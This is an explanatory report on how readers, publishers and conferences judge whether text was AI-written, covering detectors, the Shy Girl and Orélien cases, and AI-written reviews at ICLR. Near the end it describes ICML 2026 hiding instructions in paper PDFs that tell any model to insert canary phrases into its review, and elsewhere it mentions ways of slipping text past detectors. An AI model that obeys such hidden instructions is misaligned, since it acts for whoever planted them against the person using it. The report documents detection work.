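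By that measure, 38 reviews, or 4.4%, alleged AI authorship. The scoring seems fairly reliable, since it matched human judgement on 49 of the 50 reviews checked. On closer reading, two of the 38 did not mention AI. One, from 2018, speculated that the author had not personally written the book, which at that time meant a human ghostwriter. The sample consisted mostly of reviews that other shoppers had voted helpful, and half gave one star, so the 4.4% reflects the most visible criticism rather than the views of readers in general.

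Allegations appeared in 13 of 37 reviews (35.1%) of books about generative AI. The next highest rate was 5.7%, for gardening books. However, all 13 allegations concerned just three titles, and nine were about one self-published guide.

Books about generative AI may contain more AI text than other books, since many are self-published. Their subject also puts the idea of AI authorship in a reviewer's mind. Dibia found that, among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. The groups differ in more than their subject, so this doesn't prove that the subject prompted the accusations. But if it did, reviewers of AI books would share a reason to suspect AI wrongly.

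Dibia also recorded the main evidence in each of the 36 genuine accusations.

| Main evidence in the review | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor grammar, coherence or editing | 4 |
| AI output visible in the book, such as images | 4 |
| An author who seemed not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Departure from the author's known style | 1 |

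Only seven reviews cited something close to a trace of AI use, either visible AI output or an apparently fictitious author, and even this evidence varies in strength. Human authors also use pen names, and AI-generated pictures in a gardening book reveal little about who wrote the text. Several of the other reasons are complaints about quality. Four reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the expert annotators in the study by Russell and colleagues correctly associated it with human writers.

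The two accusations against books from before ChatGPT came in reviews written in 2024 and 2025. Because they are certainly wrong, they allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers make such accusations without cause. Dibia's figures imply that 223 of the critical reviews concerned books published before 2023, so 0.9% of those reviews made a false accusation. Of the 640 reviews of newer books, 34 (5.3%) made an accusation. If newer books attracted false accusations at the older books' rate, about six of the 34 would be false.

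That estimate is probably too low. Some reviews of the older books must date from before ChatGPT, when nobody could have blamed it, and other reviewers may have noticed the publication date. The estimate also rests on only two cases, which would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. That rate would account for roughly 20 of the 34 accusations. Dibia does not say whether any of the books involved AI, so the number of correct accusations is unknown.

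Dibia distinguishes ambient from corroborated suspicion to separate accusations that deserve attention from those that don't. Ambient suspicion can be little more than a complaint about quality. For example, one reviewer of a security guide offered three explanations for its faults: AI slop, poor editing, or an author whose first language was not English. Corroborated suspicion requires independent accusations that cite concrete evidence.

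Accusations against guides to computer security certificates illustrate why both requirements are necessary. Four reviewers accused one guide from an established publisher, making it one of the three most accused books in the sample. None of them mentioned visible AI output or a fictitious author. Such guides follow an exam's published objectives, so a human author is likely to write repetitive, formulaic prose. All four reviewers may have been reacting to the format.

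It is hard to verify that reviewers made their accusations independently. Amazon displays the reviews that shoppers find most helpful, and for the most accused book, half of the most helpful critical reviews alleged AI authorship. Anyone who read those before writing a review could have got the idea from them. Dibia infers that the reviews were independent because different people wrote them, but those people could have influenced each other. The argument that corroborated charges are more reliable is sensible, and Dibia proposes that platforms use it, but nobody has tested it on books whose authorship is known.

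### Accusations on Hacker News and Reddit

Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, studied accusations on a far larger scale, using 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They sampled 7,500 apparent accusations of AI use and had a language model judge whether each comment was an accusation. They also classified 300 confirmed accusations by purpose, such as mocking someone or telling them that their writing was unwelcome. These checks did not test whether the accusations were true.

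The share of accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, which does not mean that accusations themselves rose tenfold. For comparison, Miklian and Katsos tracked older words for inauthentic comments, such as "shill" and "astroturf". These did not become similarly common, so a general rise in hostility or distrust is an unlikely explanation. The spread of new slang could explain part of the change, because "slop" now makes up 94% of the pejorative mentions. Over the same period, the most common tone shifted from mockery towards gatekeeping, in which the accuser enforces a view of who or what belongs in the discussion.

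Miklian and Katsos then tested whether accusers were responding to how comments were written. They compared comments that had drawn accusations with similar comments that had not, measuring features of prose known to differ, on average, between AI and human text. These features did not predict which comments drew an accusation.

This is good evidence that accusers were mostly not reacting to the measured features, but weaker evidence about whether they were right. Miklian and Katsos describe the accused comments as human text, but who or what wrote each comment is unknown. Accusers may rely on signs that measurements of prose leave out, such as an account that posts every two minutes or a reply that ignores the question. Features that distinguished AI text in 2023 may also fail to distinguish text from newer models, or from a model whose user asked it to sound casual.

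A calculation with invented figures shows what the test could have missed. Suppose a feature appears in 30% of AI comments and 10% of human ones, and that AI was involved in 20% of the accused comments and 5% of the others. The feature would then appear in 14% of the accused comments and 11% of the others. With 400 accused comments and 2,000 others, chance alone could often produce a gap of three percentage points. A test of that one feature could therefore have missed that the accused comments were four times as likely as the others to involve AI, although 80% of them would still be human. Tests of several features together would be more sensitive.

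Miklian and Katsos conclude that accusations of AI use increasingly serve to police a community and signal membership of it rather than to identify AI. A small part of the study by Morgenstern and colleagues suggests the same. They showed students an exchange in which one person says that ghosting, or ending contact without explanation, is never acceptable. Another replies that some situations are more complicated, and the first answers that "this feels very chatgpt". When asked why the first person had written that, many students pointed to features of the reply, but some saw the comment as a way of dismissing the other person's view.

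If accusations often express disapproval, counting them can be misleading. A comment that offends many members of a forum will attract many accusers, whether or not AI wrote it. Their errors would share a cause unrelated to AI, and a large, active forum would produce more such errors than a small one.

### Agreement that carries information

The number of people in a thread matters less than the number of separate routes by which they reached their conclusion. Suppose one reader's remark that a text sounds like ChatGPT has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A hundred such remarks with a correlation of 0.2 count as about five independent ones, and their combined ratio of roughly 1.5⁵, or 7.6, would raise a 10% initial probability of AI involvement to 46%. A single trace with a ratio of 100 would raise the same 10% to 92%. The figure for the pooled remarks is approximate because it applies a formula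 for averages to likelihood ratios.

Two readers who find different traces of AI provide more evidence than two who find the same one. If one finds an invented reference and another finds a chatbot's remark elsewhere in the book, the likelihood ratios of the two traces can be multiplied, provided that neither trace makes the other more likely once it is known whether AI was involved. If both report the same remark, there is only one trace, but the second report is still useful if that reader has checked the book itself, as a forum member did with *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*.

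Agreement about style can also be informative if the readers are skilled and judge separately. The five experts had passed an accuracy test and could not see one another's answers, and their majority vote misjudged only one of 300 articles. Forum users who agree about style have usually neither passed such a test nor judged separately, and their agreement is least informative where a genre or house style gives human writing the features they associate with AI. The four accusations against the certification guide may be little stronger as evidence than one, and a thousand Wikipedia tags that link to one noticeboard discussion are only as reliable as that discussion.

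## How reader suspicion became publishers' decisions in 2026

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, the horror novel by Mia Ballard mentioned earlier. Readers had argued online for months that a chatbot wrote it. Later in the year a French prize jury, two more publishers and, reportedly, two literary agents also dropped novels amid suspicions of AI use. All the authors deny that AI wrote their books, so each institution had to decide how to weigh readers' opinions, detector scores and, in one case, the author's working files.

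### *Shy Girl*, from self-publication to cancellation

Ballard self-published the novel, about a young woman whom a man keeps as a pet, in February 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), the first reviews were positive and readers with advance copies left thousands of ratings on Goodreads. AI Productivity's *Hachette Cancels Horror Novel 'Shy Girl' Over AI Writing Allegations* gives about 4,900 ratings averaging 3.51 stars, which may include ratings from people who had already heard the accusations. Orbit, a Hachette imprint, bought the book.

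In mid-2025 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor posted reasons for thinking the novel's text was AI-generated. According to Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, the post complained about style cues: almost every noun had an adjective, many of the actions came with similes, descriptions came in threes and certain words kept recurring. The discussion spread to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, but Hachette still released the book in Britain that November.

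By early 2026 one Goodreads reviewer of the novel *Shy Girl* was "quite certain that this was written by ChatGPT", according to Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*. University Girl's *AI, Not So Shy Afterall* (2026) reports that a YouTube video called "I'm pretty sure this book is AI slop" drew 1.3 million views. Viewers who then found the same faults in the book had learned from the video what to look for, so their agreement added little evidence of AI use.

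Max Spero, the founder of the detector company Pangram, ran a test that rated 78% of the text as AI-generated. *The New York Times* did its own analysis with several detection tools and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and "an over-reliance on the rule of three", according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The newspaper took its evidence to Hachette, which dropped the American edition a day later, on March 19. Hachette also discontinued the British edition, which had sold 1,800 print copies. The American edition had been due out on May 19, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026), or in April, according to other reports.

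Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that she thinks Hachette became concerned because reviewers and readers were pushing back (*While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers*, 2026). The timing suggests that the newspaper had more influence. The cancellation came about nine months after the Reddit post but only a day after the newspaper made contact. Hachette says that it reviewed the text at length, and that Orbit decided to cancel before the article appeared (Somers, *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, 2026). Both statements could be true even if the newspaper's questions prompted the decision. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew about the online discussions, since publishers usually buy self-published books because people are talking about them.

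Ballard told the newspaper that she had not used AI, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had done so without her knowledge. She said she couldn't explain further because she was planning legal action. If her account is true, readers correctly suspected AI but were mistaken about who had used it. Hachette has not said publicly what its review found, and it remains unclear how much of the book came from a model, who used the model and what Ballard knew.

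### How AI-text detectors work

Developers train detectors such as Pangram on large collections of human and chatbot text to predict whether a person or a chatbot wrote a new passage. The Reuters Institute notes that detectors rely on much the same features as observant readers, including word choice and sentence structure.

An experiment by Minerva Suvanto and three colleagues used a much simpler detector whose workings are easier to follow. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes how they cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They then trained several programs to separate the originals from the rewrites. The most accurate was a linear model. In its basic form, such a model calculates

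score = *b* + *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃ + …,

where *n*₁ is the number of times the first word in its vocabulary appears in the passage, *w*₁ is the weight of that word, and *b* is a constant. A word that is more common in AI text gets a positive weight, and a word that is more common in human text gets a negative one. If the total is above zero, the model labels the passage AI. Training is the search for the weights that separate the two sets best.

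GPT-4.1 often replaced "said" with "remarked" or "responded", and plain adjectives such as "good" with more elaborate ones. This made the vocabulary of its rewrites more varied. Entropy, the average information in each word, measures this variety. It was 9.164 bits in the rewrites and 8.875 in the originals. The difference of 0.289 bits is equivalent to choosing from a vocabulary about 22% larger, since 2^0.289 is 1.22.

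The linear model was right 98.1% of the time. The researchers also gave 119 people pairs of excerpts and 90 seconds to say which was which. The participants got 297 of 595 right, about half. A single "remarked" is almost no evidence, but software can reliably combine hundreds of such weak cues, which is the main thing a detector can add to a reader's judgement.

However, the model achieved this high accuracy on the narrow task of distinguishing two authors from one chatbot's versions of their work. It might easily misclassify a living novelist who often uses the word "remarked". Commercial detectors train on far more varied text, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because chatbots learned their habits from human writing.

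### What a score of 78% means

Pangram's percentage is the share of a text that it rates as AI-generated or AI-assisted. People can easily misread it as a probability, but the score for *Shy Girl* does not mean there was a 22% chance that a person wrote the book.

Pangram reports its confidence separately from its result. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute submitted a short answer from ChatGPT, and Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated, with low confidence. After she edited the answer by hand, Pangram rated it 100% "moderately AI assisted".

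A high percentage of flagged passages is more informative for a novel than for a short answer. Suppose a detector divides a novel into 200 passages and wrongly flags 2% of human passages. If its errors were independent, it would flag about four passages of a human-written novel and would almost never flag 156, or 78%. But all 200 passages have the same author. If Ballard's style resembles a chatbot's, the detector could make the same mistake in every chapter. The score therefore makes random error implausible, but it does not rule out repeated errors caused by Ballard's style.

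It also fits Ballard's account. An editor who pasted each chapter into a chatbot and asked for improvements could have left AI wording throughout a novel Ballard had drafted herself.

### Where Pangram makes mistakes

Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy. Independent tests have found it good but less reliable than that. In the study by Russell and colleagues described earlier, it wrongly flagged three of the 150 human articles, or 2%. With so few errors, the true rate for such articles could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 5.7%. For a publisher checking 1,000 human-written manuscripts, a 2% error rate would produce about 20 false alarms, while a 0.02% rate would most likely produce none. The test used journalism, so the rate for novels may differ.

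According to the Reuters Institute, detectors can miss text from new models, text disguised by software, and text from base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training may give chatbots many of their verbal habits. Alexios Mantzarlis, who was looking for weaknesses in the detector Pangram, got most of his AI samples past it.

For fiction, detection depends heavily on which model the author used. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found a detection rate of 97% for literary prose from a directly prompted model, but 3% after further training on an author's works.

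The table shows what these rates would mean for a publisher who thinks 10% of submitted novels involve AI. It assumes the detector wrongly flags 2% of human novels, the same rate as Pangram's for the human articles.

| How authors who use AI produce the text | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of AI after a flag | Probability of AI after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By prompting a chatbot | 48.5 | 84% | 0.3% |
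| With a model trained on an author's works | 1.5 | 14% | 9.9% |

A clean result is reassuring if the only alternative is that the author prompted an ordinary chatbot, but almost worthless if the author may have used a specially trained model. A publisher rarely knows which is more likely, and authors who are most determined to hide their use of AI have the most reason to use a specially trained model, even though doing so is harder.

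### Why a detector may repeat a reader's mistake

Publishers usually run a novel through an AI detector because somebody has already accused its author of using AI. If readers and detectors tend to misjudge the same human-written books, a flag from the detector supports the accusation less than independent evidence would.

A detector can wrongly flag a much larger share of the human-written novels that readers suspect than of such novels in general. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 human-written novels, 500 are in a lush, formulaic style that resembles chatbot prose. Readers accuse 200 of those 500, and 190 of the other 9,500, of involving AI. The detector wrongly flags 16% of the lush novels and 0.2% of the others, whether or not readers have accused them. It therefore flags 99 of the 10,000, or about 1%, but about 32 of the 390 that attracted accusations, or more than 8%.

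A publisher who knows only the detector's 1% false-positive rate will trust a flag too much. If the detector also catches 95% of AI-written novels, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 95 for a novel picked at random, but about 11 for one that readers have already accused. For an accused novel, a publisher who started from even odds would be 99% sure after a flag, when the evidence justified only 92%.

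The evidence about *Shy Girl* overlapped because the Reddit user and, months later, the newspaper both complained about adjectives and groups of three. Using several detectors did not necessarily solve the problem, because programs trained on similar text can share errors.

A detector adds independent evidence when it uses cues that people miss, as the linear model did with the detective novels. But a publisher who sees only a percentage can't tell how much of it comes from cues the accusers had already noticed. The publisher could learn more by measuring how often the detector flags older human-written novels in the same genre and style.

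### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

The Canadian-Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien published his first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), with the Quebec publisher Boréal. Le Nouvelliste's *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize* (2026) calls it Boréal's greatest success since its founding in 1963. Grasset released the book in France on August 19, 2026. On September 2, the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's leading literary prize, included it on its first list of 16 novels.

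In mid-September an anonymous account on X, "Balance ton Claude", accused Orélien of writing almost the whole novel with AI. A Pangram analysis then supported the accusation, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Spero said the text undoubtedly contained AI writing but acknowledged that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty. Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist for *Le Figaro*, at first appeared unconnected to the account but later acknowledged belonging to the group behind it, so the two were not independent accusers.

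Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said she suspected AI before she used any detector, because of repeated turns of phrase, a rhythm of threes and a very uniform style. The detector's score could not have influenced her first impression, though a detector may respond to the same features.

Canadian journalists meanwhile found signs of plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*, an AFP report, says *La Presse* traced a 2013 newspaper column to an article in *The Philippine Star*. Radio-Canada found phrases from a 1960 book in a prize-winning novella. Orélien later admitted plagiarising passages in two early pieces but still denied using AI for the novel, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid AI dispute* (2026).

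On September 25 the Académie removed the novel from its list, calling the book "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence" (as translated in Murua, 2026: *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). It based the decision on the plagiarism and on the "converging results" of analyses by researchers and journalists. One member, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the removal.

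Both grounds are weaker than they seem. AFP reported that different detectors had given different results, and analyses that all relied on Pangram would have tended to agree whether or not Pangram was right. The plagiarism makes Orélien's assurances less credible, but it involved a newspaper column copied in 2013, before ChatGPT existed, so it is only indirect evidence about how he wrote the novel. Because the Académie cited both grounds, it is unclear whether it would have acted on the AI evidence alone.

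Orélien denied the accusation, linked the attacks to racism and promised a file proving that he had written the book. Grasset said it had "absolute trust" in his writing. Boréal defended him at first, then suspended the book's promotion and said it could neither confirm nor deny the charge.

### What Boréal found in the working files

On October 14 Boréal announced that it would keep selling the novel. A week later it ended its relationship with Orélien, and the reversal made international news, including Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026). According to Ndongo, in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, Boréal had collected all the working versions of the book and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents. Metadata is information stored with a file, such as its creation date or the program that produced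 it.

Such tags are better evidence than another detector score would have been. They don't depend on style, so whatever makes a reader wrongly suspect the prose is unlikely to have also put a tag in the file. But Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* that the tags don't show what the AI did. A file might carry the same tag whether a chatbot wrote a chapter or checked its spelling. Boréal acknowledged that it still didn't know how far Orélien had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026).

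Boréal had less to prove than the Académie, which claimed that AI had produced most of the novel. In a statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal said that AI had played a part in the writing process despite Orélien's repeated assurances that he never used it for the novel. Even minor use would contradict those assurances.

Orélien and Boréal also disagreed about when he submitted the manuscript. The journalist Hugo Meunier said in 106.9 Mauricie's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) that Orélien claimed to have submitted it in 2019, while Boréal said it had received it in 2025. A complete manuscript from 2019 would have been strong evidence for Orélien, since ChatGPT did not yet exist, although he could still have used AI in later revisions. He had not produced evidence that settled the matter by the time Boréal acted.

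RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported on October 22 that Orélien still maintained he had written the book. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reported that by mid-November the German publisher Rowohlt had cancelled its planned spring 2027 edition because of undisclosed AI use. If Rowohlt relied on Boréal's analysis, its decision is not independent evidence of AI use. In this case, a publisher considers some AI use established, the author denies it, and its extent is unknown.

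Publishers may soon have a more precise check. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *En Europe, les textes écrits par ChatGPT pourront bientôt être détectés* that OpenAI plans to put an invisible mark in text that ChatGPT generates in the European Union. Unlike metadata, the mark is part of the text and can survive copying and pasting, though rewriting may weaken it. A detector looks for this mark, so it should not flag a human author who merely sounds like a chatbot. At first, only researchers and specialised organisations will have access to OpenAI's detector, so ordinary readers will not be able to use it to test their suspicions. It also cannot identify text from models that leave no such mark.

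### Two manuscripts and their agents

In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a Nigerian chemistry doctoral student in Dallas, had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, reportedly worth $2.4 million. Fourteen bidders had competed for his first crime novel. On July 29 his agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript. According to SmarterArticles, the agency said it had questioned Falade about AI while offering the book to publishers, but parts of his account had since changed and it could no longer substantiate what he had said.

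Falade denies writing the book with AI. He acknowledged using a model on his own computer for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body. He cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development in his defence.

It is unclear who first suspected Falade. He spoke of rumours, which probably began among people in the book trade who had read or heard about the manuscript, since the novel was unpublished. The agency did not use a detector, but some industry publications reportedly ran the manuscript through Pangram. Falade says a journalist also ran it through detection software without his consent, and that the resulting report listed 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" sentences.

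Such counts mean little without the length of the text. If the report covered a novel of 80,000 words, 46 em dashes would be about one every 1,700 words, which is hardly excessive. In a sample of 5,000 words, they would be one every 109. Even at that rate, a publisher would need to know how often human crime writers use em dashes.

SmarterArticles argues that the deal collapsed because those responsible had no procedure and no threshold of proof. That criticism fits the trade as a whole, but applies less clearly to the agency. An agent vouches for an author to publishers, and Europa's stated reason was that it could no longer vouch for Falade, which is different from finding that he had used AI to write the book. Falade complained that when the rumours began "no one asked me anything". The agency's earlier questions would not resolve that complaint, because a fair check would have included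 asking him about the discrepancies and examining his drafts. It isn't clear how far the agency did either.

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens gave a similar defence of her novel *Wild Horse Country*, which her agent had reportedly dropped. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show she wrote it.

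Process evidence like this varies in strength. An author can copy a chatbot's answer into a notebook, and research notes can accompany a text that a model wrote. A long series of dated drafts, with false starts and scenes that change gradually, is harder to fabricate. Process evidence is most persuasive when someone independent examines the original files, because a list of documents in a public statement doesn't show what they contain.

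### How sure a publisher has to be

The institutions in these cases made considerably different claims about AI. None explicitly adopted either the criminal standard of proof (beyond reasonable doubt) or the usual civil standard (more likely than not).

| Institution | Decision | Stated ground | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette | Cancelled *Shy Girl* | A review of the text | No public finding |
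| Académie Goncourt | Removed Orélien's novel from its list | Analyses by others, and earlier plagiarism | AI "in all likelihood" produced most of it |
| Boréal | Will not reprint the novel or publish Orélien again | AI tags in working files | AI played some part, of unknown extent |
| Rowohlt | Cancelled the German edition | Undisclosed AI use | The author used generative AI |
| Europa Content | Withdrew Falade's manuscript | It could not substantiate his account | No public finding |

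A simple calculation shows why a publisher may drop a book that is probably human-written. Let *p* be the probability that AI wrote it, *A* the publisher's loss from publishing an AI-written book, and *H* its loss from dropping a human-written one. Publishing has an expected loss of *pA*, and dropping the book has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. Dropping it is cheaper when

*p* > *H* / (*A* + *H*).

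If *A* is four times *H*, the threshold is 20%. A publisher that cared only about its own losses would drop a book even with a 75% chance that a person wrote it. The formula leaves out the author's losses, and a publisher that counted them would need stronger evidence.

Copyright is one reason *A* may be large. American law does not protect machine-generated text without enough human authorship, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position. SmarterArticles argues that a publisher paying millions for exclusive rights needs to be sure those rights exist. Wall thinks copyright may have been a large part of Hachette's reasoning. It probably wasn't the only reason, because Hachette also discontinued the British edition, and British law offers some protection to computer-generated works. Noorda's explanation, that limits on authors' AI use tend to reflect the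 market, fits both decisions.

If publishers drop books at a threshold of 20%, a cancellation is much weaker evidence of AI use than a public admission or a finding based on working files. Wall warns that a cancellation looks like confirmation of guilt when the publisher may only have doubts.

ProudlyHuman, a company that certifies human-made work, is more careful about this distinction. It runs submitted texts through several detectors, sends unclear cases to a human reviewer and allows appeals. The Reuters Institute reports that if a text fails, the company tells the applicant only that it "could not confirm that it was human-written".

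Some publishers want to settle questions about AI use before readers raise them. Hachette already asks authors to disclose AI use, and Penguin Random House trains its editors to discuss it with authors. In France, Yaktu reports, Éditions de l'Observatoire has announced a "100% human" label, and others are considering contract clauses about working methods and the preservation of drafts and metadata. Boréal, which had to reconstruct the history of a novel after the book had become a bestseller, says it will not investigate its authors again.

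## Authors who suspected their peer reviewers of using AI

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where several other researchers score each submitted paper and write comments on it. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs these reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper.

Authors who suspect that a model wrote one of their reviews have an advantage over most suspicious readers because they know the paper well enough to tell when a criticism doesn't fit it.

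### Complaints about ICLR 2026

In November 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the reviews of papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. Dozens of researchers raised concerns on social media about AI use in the reviews and papers, according to a *Nature* article that Pam (2025) quotes in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. They pointed to invented citations and to long but vague comments. Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the reviews he received as "very verbose with lots of bullet points". The reviews also called for statistical analyses that reviewers in his field don't normally request.

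The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects other examples. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, perhaps because a model couldn't read the figures. Another said information was missing that was actually in the paper, and the authors withdrew their submission. A third pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its opening remarks.

Those remarks leave little doubt about AI use. The complaint about missing information is much weaker evidence, since a human reviewer in a hurry can overlook a paragraph too. ICLR's reviewers are anonymous, and none appears to have publicly admitted using AI in these cases.

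Neubig wanted proof, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews for AI-generated text. Max Spero of Pangram answered the next day, and his company screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector rated 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. The papers contained less AI text, and only 9% were more than half AI-generated.

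### What the 21% includes

Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits when people believe that AI text is common and that its product can find it. But Emi tested the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It rated none of them as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited. Even if it wrongly rated 1 in 10,000 human reviews as fully AI-generated, it would make only about eight such mistakes in 75,800 reviews.

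An independent test supports the low error rate but shows that "fully AI-generated" is too strong. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues took reviews from 2017 and earlier and had models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers.

| How the review came about | Share that Pangram rated "AI" |
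|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and instructions | 97.0–99.3% |

Polishing explains little of the 21%. If every ICLR reviewer had written their own review and asked a model only to polish it, Pangram would have flagged about 3% of reviews. The share rose to around 20% when loosely worded instructions led the model to add its own content, which a reviewer might not notice.

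Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes are a bigger problem for the estimate, because Pangram counts nearly all of them as AI. The 21% is probably a fair estimate of the share of reviews whose sentences came mostly from a model. It is a less reliable measure of how many reviewers left the judgement to a model, which worried the authors most.

Saha and colleagues caution that Pangram's training data may have included their human reviews, which would make its 0% look better than it should. But Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, also found a large rise in AI-generated reviews using a separate detector, which they trained on ICLR reviews from 2021 and imitations by a DeepSeek model. It flagged 0.1% of sampled reviews from ICLR 2022, none from 2023, 7.3% from 2024 and 20.0% from 2025, the year before Pangram's scan.

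Other detectors disagree considerably. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that, of 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, MELD flagged 37.1% and GigaCheck 14.3%. Much of the difference may come from polished text, since MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%.

### How ICLR's organisers responded

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, though having a model write the whole review could violate its code of ethics. Soon after the complaints, the organisers announced that they would use detectors to select suspicious reviews and let area chairs judge them. They asked authors to report bad reviews confidentially, with evidence such as false claims or invented references.

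The organisers later reported in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* that ICLR had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had rated as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one factor in deciding whether a review was low quality. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the writing but had made sound judgements. They said they would drop reviewers if area chairs repeatedly flagged their work as poor.

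The retrospective does not report how many authors complained or how many complaints the area chairs upheld, so the accuracy of the authors' accusations is unknown. Even an upheld complaint would have established only that a review was bad, not that AI wrote it.

### Invented references in conference papers

Reviewers, also an audience for the papers, missed some of the AI errors in them. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that in December 2025 the detector company GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims in ICLR submissions, and that several human reviewers had overlooked them. Reviewers have many papers to read and little time to look up every reference.

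ICLR used software to extract the references from each paper and search for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging genuine works because the authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs, who run the conference's reviewing, then checked them again by hand. At least three people examined each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be invented and let its authors appeal.

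They rejected 779 submissions for breaches of all kinds but did not say how many had invented references. Still, checking whether the cited works exist could settle individual cases, which a style detector can't do.

NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, relied more heavily on style. Saha and colleagues report that it rejected 178 submissions to its track for opinion papers, 18.4% of the total, for substantial AI use. It based the rejections on the share of passages that Pangram flagged, along with authors' declarations and patterns of submission. As with the score for *Shy Girl*, a high share makes random error unlikely but does not rule out a repeated error caused by the author's style.

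### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested its reviewers in a way that did not depend on style. It had two rules for reviewing at its 2026 meeting. One prohibited AI, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. The other allowed reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews. Under ICML's policy, authors could insist on the stricter rule for their papers if they were willing to follow it when reviewing.

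The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), describe the test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They compiled 170,000 phrases, randomly picked two for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF for any model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not normally see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

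The organisers found such phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed to use no AI. Someone read every flagged review to check that the reviewer hadn't just noticed the instruction and mentioned it. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers themselves, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers. The organisers found that 51 of the 506 had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They deleted every review by those 51 people and removed them as reviewers.

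Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. They also thanked reviewers who had written to admit breaking the rule.

### Why random phrases are stronger evidence than style

The chance of a false match is low because the organisers picked two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000. If a human reviewer's text happened to contain seven phrases from the list, the probability that both of the paper's phrases were among them would be about (7/170,000)², or 1 in 590 million. If each of the roughly 53,000 ICML reviews under the no-AI rule contained seven of the phrases, the probability of even one false match would be about 1 in 11,000, close to the organisers' figure.

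Even a reviewer who wrote like a chatbot and habitually used 50 of the phrases would have only about a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the two that the organisers had picked.

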